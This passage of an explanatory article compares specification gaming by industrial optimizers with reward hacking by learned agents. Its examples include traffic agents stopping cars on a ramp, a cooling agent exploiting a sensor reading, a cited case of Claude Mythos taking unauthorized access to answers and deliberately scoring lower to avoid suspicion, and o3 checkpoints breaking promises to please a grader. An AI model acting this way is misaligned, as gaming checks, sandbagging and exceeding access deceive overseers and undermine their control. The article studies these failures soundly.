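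| 25°C | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 1.30 |
| 28°C | 1,060 | 260 | 1,320 | 1.25 |
| 31°C | 1,150 | 235 | 1,385 | 1.20 |

Raising the temperature setting from 25°C to 28°C adds 60 kW of fan power and saves 40 kW of cooling, so total power rises by 20 kW even though PUE falls from 1.30 to about 1.25. An optimizer minimizing total power would choose 25°C, but one minimizing PUE would choose 31°C, the warmest setting available, and use 85 kW more for the same computing. This would apply to both conventional optimizers and learned cooling controllers.

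PUE is a flawed measure because it equals 1 plus the ratio of non-IT energy to IT energy. Using more IT energy therefore improves the score, even if the extra energy does no useful work, unless non-IT energy rises by at least the same proportion. Cutting wasted IT energy can likewise make the score worse. Suppose the operator of the 25°C data centre switches off idle servers that draw 200 kW, which also saves 40 kW of cooling. Total power drops from 1,300 to 1,060 kW, but PUE worsens from 1.30 to about 1.33.

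### What happens in warmer data centres

Tests with real servers have found the turning point that the table assumes. Data Center Knowledge's *Raise the Temperature, Fight the Fans* reports on the Chill-Off 2 tests, whose team included staff from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Energy use fell as the air in front of the servers warmed to 80°F (27°C), then rose sharply above that temperature as the fans sped up. In a separate study for a financial company, with 20 kW of equipment in each rack, fan energy increased sixfold once the supply air passed 75°F (24°C).

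*Experimental Analysis of Server Fan Control Strategies* reports tests of a server in a wind tunnel that reproduced data-centre conditions. It applied the results to a data centre cooled by outside air and confirmed that PUE can be lower even when total power is higher. The manufacturer's fan settings gave the lowest energy use.

Energy Star, the US efficiency programme, gives an example in *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* in which an operator raises the inlet air from 79°F to 84°F. Cooling energy falls by 10%, IT energy rises by 20%, and the total rises by 8%, or 80,000 kWh. If cooling accounts for all the non-IT energy, these percentages imply that PUE improves from 1.67 to 1.50. The figures are illustrative, not measured, and a 20% increase in IT energy is a lot for a rise of 5°F.

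Fans are only part of the problem. Jon Summers of the research institute RISE told Data Center Dynamics that hotter processors leak more current, and so draw more power for the same work, however the operator cools them. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) uses measurements from a liquid-cooled server that was training a machine learning model with coolant at 24, 39 and 47°C. Its power rose by about 0.28% for each degree. At that rate, servers that draw 1,000 kW with coolant at 20°C would draw about 56 kW more at 40°C. PUE would improve because all of the extra power would count as IT power.

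Warmer air can still save energy overall. In 2008 Intel ran 450 servers for ten months without external cooling, at temperatures up to 33°C, and said it had saved 67% of its power budget. *Cooling Efficiency Algorithms*, a post by Upsite, which sells airflow products, objects that the early tests showing a reversal between 77°F and 80°F left out chilled-water plants and economizers. An economizer cools with outside air or water when the weather allows, and a warmer target lets it do so for more of the year. The cooling savings can then outweigh the extra fan power at temperatures where they would not in a simple test room.

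The best temperature therefore depends on the servers, the cooling plant and the climate. An operator can find it only by tracking total energy for a given amount of computing, because PUE cannot show where the savings stop. None of these tests involved an optimizer that minimized PUE, so they show that PUE fails as a proxy, but they don't document a case of specification gaming. A manager who warms a building to meet a PUE target is gaming the target, as Goodhart's law describes.

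Counting server fans as cooling would partly fix the measure. If fans account for 50 of the 1,000 kW at 25°C and 110 of the 1,060 kW at 28°C, the remaining IT load is 950 kW in both cases. The corrected ratio then rises with total power, from 1.37 to 1.39. This correction would still miss the leakage inside the processors.

Neither PUE nor total electricity accounts for water. Some cooling systems evaporate water to reduce the load on their electrical equipment, and *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025), a report on particle physics facilities, notes that using more water this way can improve PUE. An optimizer that minimized total electricity could also use a great deal of water to save a little power, even in a dry region, unless its owners set a price or a limit on the water.

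## What happens when learned agents do the same jobs?

A learned agent usually chooses actions using thousands or millions of numbers set by training, rather than written instructions like an optimizer's, so the practical way to find out what it will do is to run it. The clearest cases of specification gaming by learned agents come from simulations. Agents that control real equipment have a better record, but engineers have constrained them with fixed rules, and much of the evidence comes from companies that built or sold them.

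### Cars stopped on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards in four simulations. In one, cars join a highway from a ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent sets the acceleration of the rest. The true reward, which measures what the designers want, favours short journeys, but the agent's training rewarded high average speed.

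Small agents merged and slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and two are waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 25, the average speed is 25. If the two cars stay stopped on the ramp and never arrive, the average is about 27.3, so the score is 9% higher.

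Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in all and varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | True aim | Fault in the proxy | Did larger agents do worse on the true aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, gentle acceleration | Acceleration penalized too little | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane changes penalized too little | Yes, suddenly |
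| Traffic | Same | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Health cost penalized too little | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Video game | Points, with smooth flying | Smooth flying given too little weight | No |
| Video game | Same | Penalty for shooting added | No |
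| Insulin doses | Low cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped sharply once the agents passed a certain size. Anyone extrapolating from small agents alone would have missed the drop. Training time also mattered. In the video game, larger networks did no harm with the proxy that undervalued smooth flying, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

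These results support the earlier suspicion that a strong search can find exploits that a weaker one misses. The small traffic agents had the same faulty reward as the large ones and behaved better because they were worse at maximizing it.

Whether some of the other results count as failures depends on whose preferences are used. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored badly because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before much illness was visible. In the insulin simulation, the larger agent reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but spent more on insulin than it saved in hospital visits. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit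 per 4,200 units or so. Many patients would still want the safer treatment. The traffic case is much less debatable because no passenger wants to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect faulty agents without the true reward, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a small agent that people had judged acceptable. On the task that rewarded speed, their three detectors rated a faulty agent more suspicious than a sound one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each detector was right less than 60% of the time on at least one of the five tasks.

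### Staying close to ordinary driving

Average speed is a sensible proxy as long as people drive normally, because fast traffic usually means short journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming by an agent trained on a reward. The definition starts from a base policy, an existing way of acting such as simulated human driving. A measure is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. An agent trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

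Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is narrower than the test used here for specification gaming. It excludes the chemical plant in the earlier example, which settled below its best profit but still earned more than it had at the start.

Their remedy is to penalize the agent for leaving the situations in which the proxy is trustworthy:

Maximize proxy reward − λ·√χ², where λ = σ·√(1 − r²)

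Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under that policy. A weaker correlation brings a larger penalty. The term χ² measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is the agent's share of time in it divided by the base policy's share. χ² is the average of these ratios over the agent's own time, minus one.

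If human drivers stand still on the ramp 1% of the time, χ² is about 0.01 for an agent that does so 2% of the time and about 24 for one that does so half the time. If r is 0.6, the accompanying theorem guarantees a gain in true reward only when the proxy reward rises by more than 0.08 standard deviations for the first agent and 3.9 for the second. The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that does something the base policy never does.

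Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy in simulations of the same three practical problems. They also tried a simpler penalty that compares only the actions the agent and the base policy would choose in a given situation. Scores closer to zero are better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
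| Proxy reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Best penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Best penalty that includes situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulation, training on speed alone gave a result 25 times worse than simulated human driving. Training on the true reward removed the failure. The best penalty achieved about five sixths of the true reward's improvement in traffic, but only about a fifth in the epidemic simulation.

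The insulin results show why comparing actions may not be enough. The true aim was health and the proxy put weight on saving money, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' setup. An agent can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step, so no single dose looks strange, yet still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty on situations catches this because the blood sugar readings become unusual.

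The table somewhat overstates how well the remedy would work in practice, because each figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble identifying the best one. The remedy also relies on the base policy's habits being safe, which they would not be if it drove like the Chinese delivery riders.

### Cooling two real sites

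Few learned controllers have run a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested a controller in a real one. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live tests, among the best documented, by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls. The sites were a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, a learned agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran the chiller plant, which cools the water for the air conditioning, on alternate days for three months.

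The agent's reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. That reward is highest when the plant is switched off, so the team had to express everything else the occupants and managers wanted as constraints. The team ended up with 59 constraints on the settings the agent could choose and 24 on measurements such as water temperature.

Every five minutes, the software generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within the 59 limits. Ten neural networks predict how each combination will affect energy use and the 24 constrained measurements. The software discards any combination that seems likely to break a limit, with a safety margin that grows when the networks disagree. It normally picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding another penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time, it tries a promising but uncertain combination to gather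 data.

This is nearly an ordinary optimizer with a learned model in place of written equations. The penalties for disagreement between the networks help counter the optimizer's curse, since a combination that looks good only because of one network's error loses some of its advantage.

Facility managers could tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they found it very hard to list all the rules beforehand. The developers Lawless and colleagues interviewed had much the same trouble with their clients. At the cooling plants, though, the errors that Luo and colleagues describe mostly made the rules too strict. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted combination, so the old controller took over. At other times the team saw the old controller doing something useful that the agent's rules forbade, and worked with Trane to relax them. People can notice overly strict rules in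 these ways, but they may not notice a missing rule until someone complains about the building.

The team also found a fault in the networks that an ordinary accuracy check would have missed. The old controller had varied many settings so little that a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's cooling demand while ignoring the settings, which made it useless for choosing them. The team therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when demand is 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) but saves energy at 800 tons, and a usable network should predict both effects. The team decided whether to deploy a new network mainly by its results on these tests, even when its ordinary prediction error was higher. The team also trained the networks only on data from periods when the agent was in control, though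 it had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

The team used fixed rules to choose how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the agent. A chiller should not switch on or off more than once in two hours, but the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes. The shop whose plan was shorter than its delivery time had the same problem.

Luo and colleagues count one of the agent's behaviours as an improvement, but it could have been specification gaming if the facts had been slightly different. The supply water could be no warmer than 45°F, as measured by the main supply thermometer. A thermometer inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the main one. The agent set that chiller to 47°F, the main thermometer showed 45°F, and the plant saved energy. The agent had corrected for a bad sensor if the main thermometer was right, but if that thermometer was reading too low, the agent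 was exploiting the error and the water was warmer than the managers allowed. The agent would have scored equally well in either case because the constraint applied to the reading rather than the water's actual temperature.

The agent used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the campus and 13% less at the complex, and it stayed within the limits about as often. These savings are respectable because the team had tuned the rule-based controller before the tests. If the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the rule-based controller took over, and staff had to flip a switch before the agent could resume. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the tests as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

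### A colder house

Energy savings can make a controller look better than it is. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of running a heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana. One was model predictive control, which uses a model of the house to plan 24 hours ahead and replans every hour. The other was a learned agent, which ran from late January to late February 2025. They compared both with the heat pump's ordinary thermostat control.

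After an adjustment for the weather, the agent saved 20.9% of the heating energy and model predictive control saved 18.1%. But the agent also kept the house colder, at an average of 18.3°C, compared with 19.1°C under model predictive control and 19.9°C under the ordinary thermostat. The occupants' schedule called for an average of 19.5°C. When Mulayim and colleagues also adjusted for indoor temperature, the agent's saving fell to 8.0% and model predictive control's to 11.3%. The test was too short to show which controller was better on either measure, but it does show that much of the agent's apparent saving came from supplying less heat.

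The designers had the agent learn how much weight to give comfort, partly by imitating past operation. The weight started close to zero, and the house became cold. The occupants complained on the second day, and the agent quickly raised the weight. They complained twice more when the house was at 18°C, exactly what their schedule specified for those hours, so the schedule too was only a proxy for comfort.

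Some of the other numbers the agent learned made little sense. The cost it assigned to the heat pump's electricity fell to zero, and sunshine came to have a cooling effect in its model of the house. Mulayim and colleagues could not fully explain these results, although the house still ran reasonably well. An engineer reviewing a conventional specification would probably have questioned both numbers before installing it.

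### The closed valve

In a hotel project, designers removed an exploit from the reward before giving the agent control. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe an agent that recommends how far to open the chilled-water valves in a hotel's air conditioning. Its reward combines penalties for discomfort and for using more energy than a target with smaller penalties for moving or opening the valve. The formula also allows a bonus for using less energy than the target. Ali and colleagues set this bonus to zero because with it an agent could earn reward by keeping a valve closed while comfort fell sharply.

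The discomfort penalty stops rising once the temperature is 2°C from the target, however hot the room becomes. With the weights the project chose, the maximum penalty is 0.4 per step, so a bonus worth more than that would outweigh any amount of discomfort. The cap caused problems even without a bonus. In one simulated run, the temperature was more than 2°C off target for between 11% and 51% of the steps, and during those steps the agent had nothing to gain from a small improvement.

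The simulator also had faults. Ali and colleagues built it from the building's records, in which valves tend to be open when rooms are hot because the existing controller opens them to cool the rooms. For some units, the simulator reproduced that association instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. In the first version for a second hotel, energy use fell as valves opened on 26 of 45 units, whereas in the real data it rose. An agent trained in that simulator could have learned to save energy by opening valves.

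Corrections to the simulator helped, but Ali and colleagues eventually abandoned it. The new agent learns from recorded operation, with a penalty for departing from the settings that the current agent would choose. Like the penalty that failed in the insulin simulation, this one applies to actions. A fixed rule also limits each change in a valve to ten percentage points, but a series of small changes could still close a valve in under an hour.

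Since September 2026, the earlier version has been giving advice for 104 units in one of the hotels. The ordinary controller still runs these units and the advice is not acted on, so the trial cannot yet show any effect on comfort or energy. For one class of units that the agent had never trained on, it tends to recommend either opening the valve fully or closing it, but this has not affected guests.

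### Four years on a distillation column

An ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has had a learned agent in direct control for much longer. The agent adjusts two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient in the synthetic rubber the company makes. Operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that supplied the agent, announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after a test of almost a year.

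The agent trained on a simulator built with plant data. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It then ran the valves by itself for 35 days in early 2022. Fixed limits, alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block unsafe operation) stayed in place, and operators could switch the agent off at any time. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 talk in which an ENEOS manager described more than four years of routine use without problems caused by the agent. The agent used about 40% less steam than manual control.

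In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators now see those movements as something to learn from. The behaviour was surprising, but the owners accepted the results, so it was not specification gaming.

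This is good evidence that a learned agent can do such a job for years, but weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, because Yokogawa sells the system and sponsored Control Global's coverage. The task also left fairly little room for gaming. The agent had only two valves to move, and a bad result would have shown up in the liquid level or the quality of the butadiene, which the plant has to monitor anyway. In the merging-traffic task, by contrast, the cars the agent had stopped barely affected its score.

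### When a language model writes the specification

A learned system can also formulate the problem. A manager can describe a planning problem to a language model, which writes the objective and constraints and passes them to an ordinary solver. If the model gets either wrong, the solver may report an "optimal" answer to the wrong problem.

Suppose a workshop has 120 hours of labour. A table takes four hours and earns $50, and a chair takes two hours and earns $20. The workshop sells its tables in sets, so it needs at least four chairs for every table. With t tables and c chairs, the correct formulation is:

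Maximize 50t + 20c subject to 4t + 2c ≤ 120, c ≥ 4t, and t, c ≥ 0.

The best plan is 10 tables and 40 chairs, for $1,300. If the language model leaves out the rule about chairs, the solver recommends 30 tables and no chairs, for $1,500. The solver correctly reports "optimal" in both cases, because each plan is the best one under the rules it was given.

"Optimal" means that no plan permitted by the written constraints scores better. In the faulty version, multiplying the labour constraint by 12.5 gives 50t + 25c ≤ 1,500. A plan earns 50t + 20c, which is never larger than the left side, so no plan can earn more than $1,500. This proof doesn't use the rule about chairs, so it holds even though that rule is missing.

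Someone who asked for several formulations and kept the one with the highest profit would tend to select one with a missing constraint. Removing a constraint keeps every permitted plan available and may add others, so the best score can only stay the same or improve.

Other solver messages are more informative. If the language model left out the labour limit, the solver would report that profit was unbounded, an obvious warning. If the model wrote contradictory rules, the solver would report that no plan was possible, much as the cooling agent sometimes ran out of permitted settings. Neither message appears when the remaining constraints still allow a finite and plausible-looking answer.

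Checking the final answer against a known one is better but can miss the same error. Suppose chairs earned $30 instead of $20. The best plan would then be 60 chairs and no tables, with or without the missing rule, so the faulty formulation would pass. The error would appear only when prices changed and tables became worth making.

A more direct check is to test the constraints on plans that people have already judged. The workshop knows it cannot sell 30 tables and no chairs, so if the formulation permits that plan, a rule is missing. If it forbids a plan that the workshop has carried out successfully, a rule is too strict. The cooling team found some of its own mistakes in this second way. The workshop still has to think of the bad plans itself, because sensible people seldom carry them out and its records will contain few.

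## Are these the same failures as alignment failures in learned agents?

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system works toward something its designers did not want. Many alignment failures come from a faulty specification, and these closely resemble the industrial cases. Others come from what the system learned in training and can occur even when the specification is correct. A conventional solver learns nothing, so it cannot fail this way.

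### An old warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the common problem early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was concerned with machines that act too fast for anyone to stop them in time. He wrote that people who use such a machine had better be sure that it has the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsalable bottles pile up, and the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This failure doesn't require machine learning. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned from war games and won on points but sacrificed national survival.

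He thought learning made the problem worse. Checkers programs of his day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He expected designers who used such methods to lack an effective understanding of how a machine reached its conclusions, whereas the owner of the bottle factory could have read the factory's objective at any time.

Stuart Russell argues that AI shares one "standard model" with control theory, operations research, statistics and economics. People supply a fixed objective, and the machine searches for the best way to achieve it. Russell considers this model unworkable for capable machines in the real world, because people can seldom specify what they want completely and correctly. If he is right about the shared design, an incomplete objective should cause similar trouble in all these fields. But many incomplete objectives do no harm, so it is important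 to know under what conditions they do.

### How a search uses up what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this with a mathematical model of a person and a machine. It makes these assumptions:

- The person values several features of the world and would always like more of each.
- Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more of them.
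- Each feature has a floor, a level below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's objective counts only some of the features, and its score rises whenever one of those increases.
- The machine keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles into a final state, every feature omitted from its score ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts. This would raise its score, so it would not have settled yet.

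The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. Because space and attention are limited, the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. The starting levels below are invented.

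| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective is useful at first, because revenue and engagement start out low and are easy to raise. Someone who checked only partway through would conclude that the objective worked. By the end, the true value is lower than at the start.

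In this example, the floor of zero limits the damage. A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. It assumes that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, which is typical when each extra unit of a feature adds less value or uses more resources. Under that assumption, optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually push the person's wellbeing below any chosen level if at least one omitted feature has a low enough floor.

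### Which industrial cases fit the theorem

The four-week inventory plan fits well. Its objective included the cost of buying stock but left out the value of stock remaining at the end, so the optimizer cut orders late in the plan to zero. The loss was limited to $800 because a shop cannot order fewer than zero units.

Louisville's bus scheduling fits the proof less closely. The proof relies on turning any small saving into a slightly better score, but buses come in whole numbers. Cutting the spare time between runs improved the score where it saved a bus, but cutting three minutes without saving a bus did not.

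In the café example, giving both baristas a night's rest used no resources, so the theorem makes no prediction. Its reasoning applies only when longer rests mean paying for more hours.

The theorem does not cover faulty predictions, because it assumes that the machine has exact information about what is possible and measures every feature correctly. Doyle's regulator and the chemical plant that lost 11% of its profit had reasonable objectives but wrong models. The theorem therefore explains failures of omission, which developers describe as common, but it does not apply to many of the failures in process control.

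Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much broader definition in 2022. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) restates it: a proxy is hackable if one way of acting scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true aim. Suppose the true value in Rajgopal's two-variable problem is 20x₁ + 15x₂ and the optimizer maximizes 20x₁ + 10x₂. Moving from x₁ = 60, x₂ = 15 to x₁ = 70, x₂ = 0 raises the score from 1,350 to 1,400 but lowers the true value from 1,425 to 1,400. The proxy is therefore hackable, but the best plan is x₁ = 70, x₂ = 20 under either objective, so maximizing the proxy does no harm.

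Nearly every industrial objective is hackable in this sense. If two linear objectives are not positive multiples of each other, some change in the plan raises one and lowers the other, and the constraints usually allow that change for at least some plans. Hackability means that a bad trade exists, but whether the search makes it depends on the constraints.

### Choosing the option that looks best

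The optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006, can occur even when nothing has been omitted. Suppose every option is worth 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 if there are 2 options, 1.54 if there are 10 and 2.51 if there are 100.

The choice does no harm in this example because all the options are equally good. If the true values also vary, with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation as the errors, the best-looking of 100 options has an average estimate of 3.55 and an average true value of half that. The owner will be disappointed, but will still do much better than by choosing at random.

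Real harm comes when some estimates are much less reliable than others. For example, with the true values unchanged, option A might look worth 3 with an error variance of 1, and option B worth 4 with an error variance of 4. The expected true value is the estimate multiplied by 1/(1 + error variance), which gives 1.5 for A and 0.8 for B. An optimizer that uses the uncorrected estimates picks B. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of correction.

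The arithmetic is the same whether a solver or a training process does the selecting, and so are most of the ways a proxy can fail. In a 2018 paper, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, and examples of each are easy to find in both solvers and learned agents.

| Form | How the proxy fails | Industrial example | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error | Large estimated gains in the simulated refugee assignments | Cooling settings that a network overrates |
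| Extremal | The proxy tracks the aim in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones | Dry weight as a measure of fullness | Average speed when cars stop on the ramp |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy does not affect the aim as past records suggest | High-fare sales as a measure of demand, in the spiral-down effect | The hotel simulator that associated open valves with hot rooms |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A driver who marks parcels as delivered too early | A model that tells its grader what it expects the grader to reward |

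The two kinds of failure differ in the adversarial row. A person exploits the measure in the industrial example, while the trained system does so in the learned-agent example. Someone can use such a strategy against a solver, but a solver can't carry one out because it has no goals of its own.

### What a solver lacks

An engineer can read a solver's objective and know what the solver will try to maximize. In reinforcement learning, the reward may be just as readable, as in the traffic simulation, where it was average speed. But training only uses the reward to shape the agent, and nobody can directly read what the agent learned to aim for.

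The people who build an optimizer list the decisions it can make. The program that planned the dinners could choose how many packages to buy, but it could not edit the table of vitamins. Language models that write and run code have far more freedom. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An optimizer could do something similar only if its list of permitted decisions included both taking the answers and hiding that it had taken them.

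These advantages are smaller in practice than they sound. Most of the trouble comes from what is missing from an objective, which reading it does not reveal. Louisville's school district saw a draft with the 40-minute allowance and did not object. A list of decisions also omits their consequences, as the delivery platforms' time limits suggest. Some industrial optimizers now contain neural networks, so only part of their specification is readable.

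### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns a goal that fits its training and then pursues it in new conditions where it no longer fits. In the best-known example, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. Højmark and colleagues compare this with a program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray.

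The reward for the coin was correct, so this was not specification gaming. A solver given the coin's new position would compute a new route to it. The closest industrial parallel is the workshop formulation that lacked a rule about chairs and still gave the right plan until prices changed. But someone could find that gap by reading the formulation and close it by adding one line.

Reward-seeking is a more troubling version, in which the learned goal is the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. A model with this goal behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues taught two copies of the same model opposite things about its grader by training them on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost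 and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Then they gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The later version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities relative to one another changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely become more suggestible.

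Those rates do not describe the public version of o3, because the tested versions had no safety training. The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and finding no such effect. This was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

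### How training can spread a trait nobody rewarded

Several researchers are trying to explain when such traits appear. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident. These answers happen to be correct more often, so they receive an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the others. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60% in one round and to 69% in the next, even though the reward does not directly depend on confidence. In a small experiment where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, the equation closely tracked the spread of a trait that was only correlated with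 quality.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a trick that works on one kind of task helps only there, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. This is plausible, but a toy model is weak evidence about large models.

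Unlike a learned agent, a solver carries nothing over from last week's roster. If it repeats a mistake, the cause is in the specification or in the data people feed back to it. This is the strongest reason for treating the two kinds of failure separately. Correcting a solver's specification removes the cause, but correcting a learned agent's reward changes the agent only through further training, which may not change its learned goal.

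### Whose purpose went into the machine?

Asking whether a machine did what its owners wanted can hide a disagreement about what they should want. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) that every step of building an optimizer involves value judgments, even though the result looks objective. Most of their examples come from operations research, but they also apply the argument to machine learning, where designers sometimes choose an error measure just because it is easy to compute.

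In one of their examples, a shirt company minimizes the cost of its cloth and ends up with a supplier whose factory is dangerous. The company may have overlooked working conditions or deliberately left them out. The equations are the same either way, so a reader can tell from the objective what it omits but not whether the omission was deliberate.

It also matters whether a specification treats a value as an objective or a constraint. A city could let private firms run its transport for profit, provided they serve poor neighbourhoods to some minimum standard, or it could have a public agency provide as much access as possible within a budget. Both arrangements include access and money, but the firms have no reason to exceed the minimum. Laufer and colleagues observe that the best solution tends to lie exactly at such a limit. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, since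 a minimum standard acts as a higher floor. Making a value the only objective can be equally wrong, because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, the safest possible car would stay parked.

This view fits the scheduling cases best. The Dutch railway's first duty rules favored punctuality over its crews' interests, and Starbucks may have objected more to the publicity than to its rosters. The people affected had no say, and that may matter more than the technical mistake that the word "misspecified" suggests. A learned agent trained to cut the wage bill would raise the same issue.

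This account doesn't explain all the failures, although Laufer and colleagues do include bad measurements, feedback loops and faulty approximations in their list of neglected problems. Nobody disagreed about the purpose of Doyle's regulator, and the airline in the spiral-down example wanted to sell more high-fare seats, so giving more people a say would not have found the error in either model.

### The two kinds of system compared

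The middle column below describes agents like those in the traffic and cooling examples. The entries are typical, and a particular system may differ.

| Property | Solver with written equations | Learned controller | Language model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read what it is told to maximize? | Yes | Usually | Partly; some graders are themselves trained models |
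| Can people read what it actually aims for? | Yes, it is the same thing | No | No; its written reasoning gives incomplete evidence |
| Who decides what actions are possible? | The modeller lists them | Usually the designer lists them | Often nobody lists them in full |
| Can it exploit an omission or a wrong model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it learn a goal different from the stated one? | No | Yes | Yes |
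| Can it take account of its overseers? | Only if someone models them | Unlikely in a narrow task | Yes, and some do |
| What does a correction require? | A new line and another run | Usually more training | More training, which may leave the learned goal in place |

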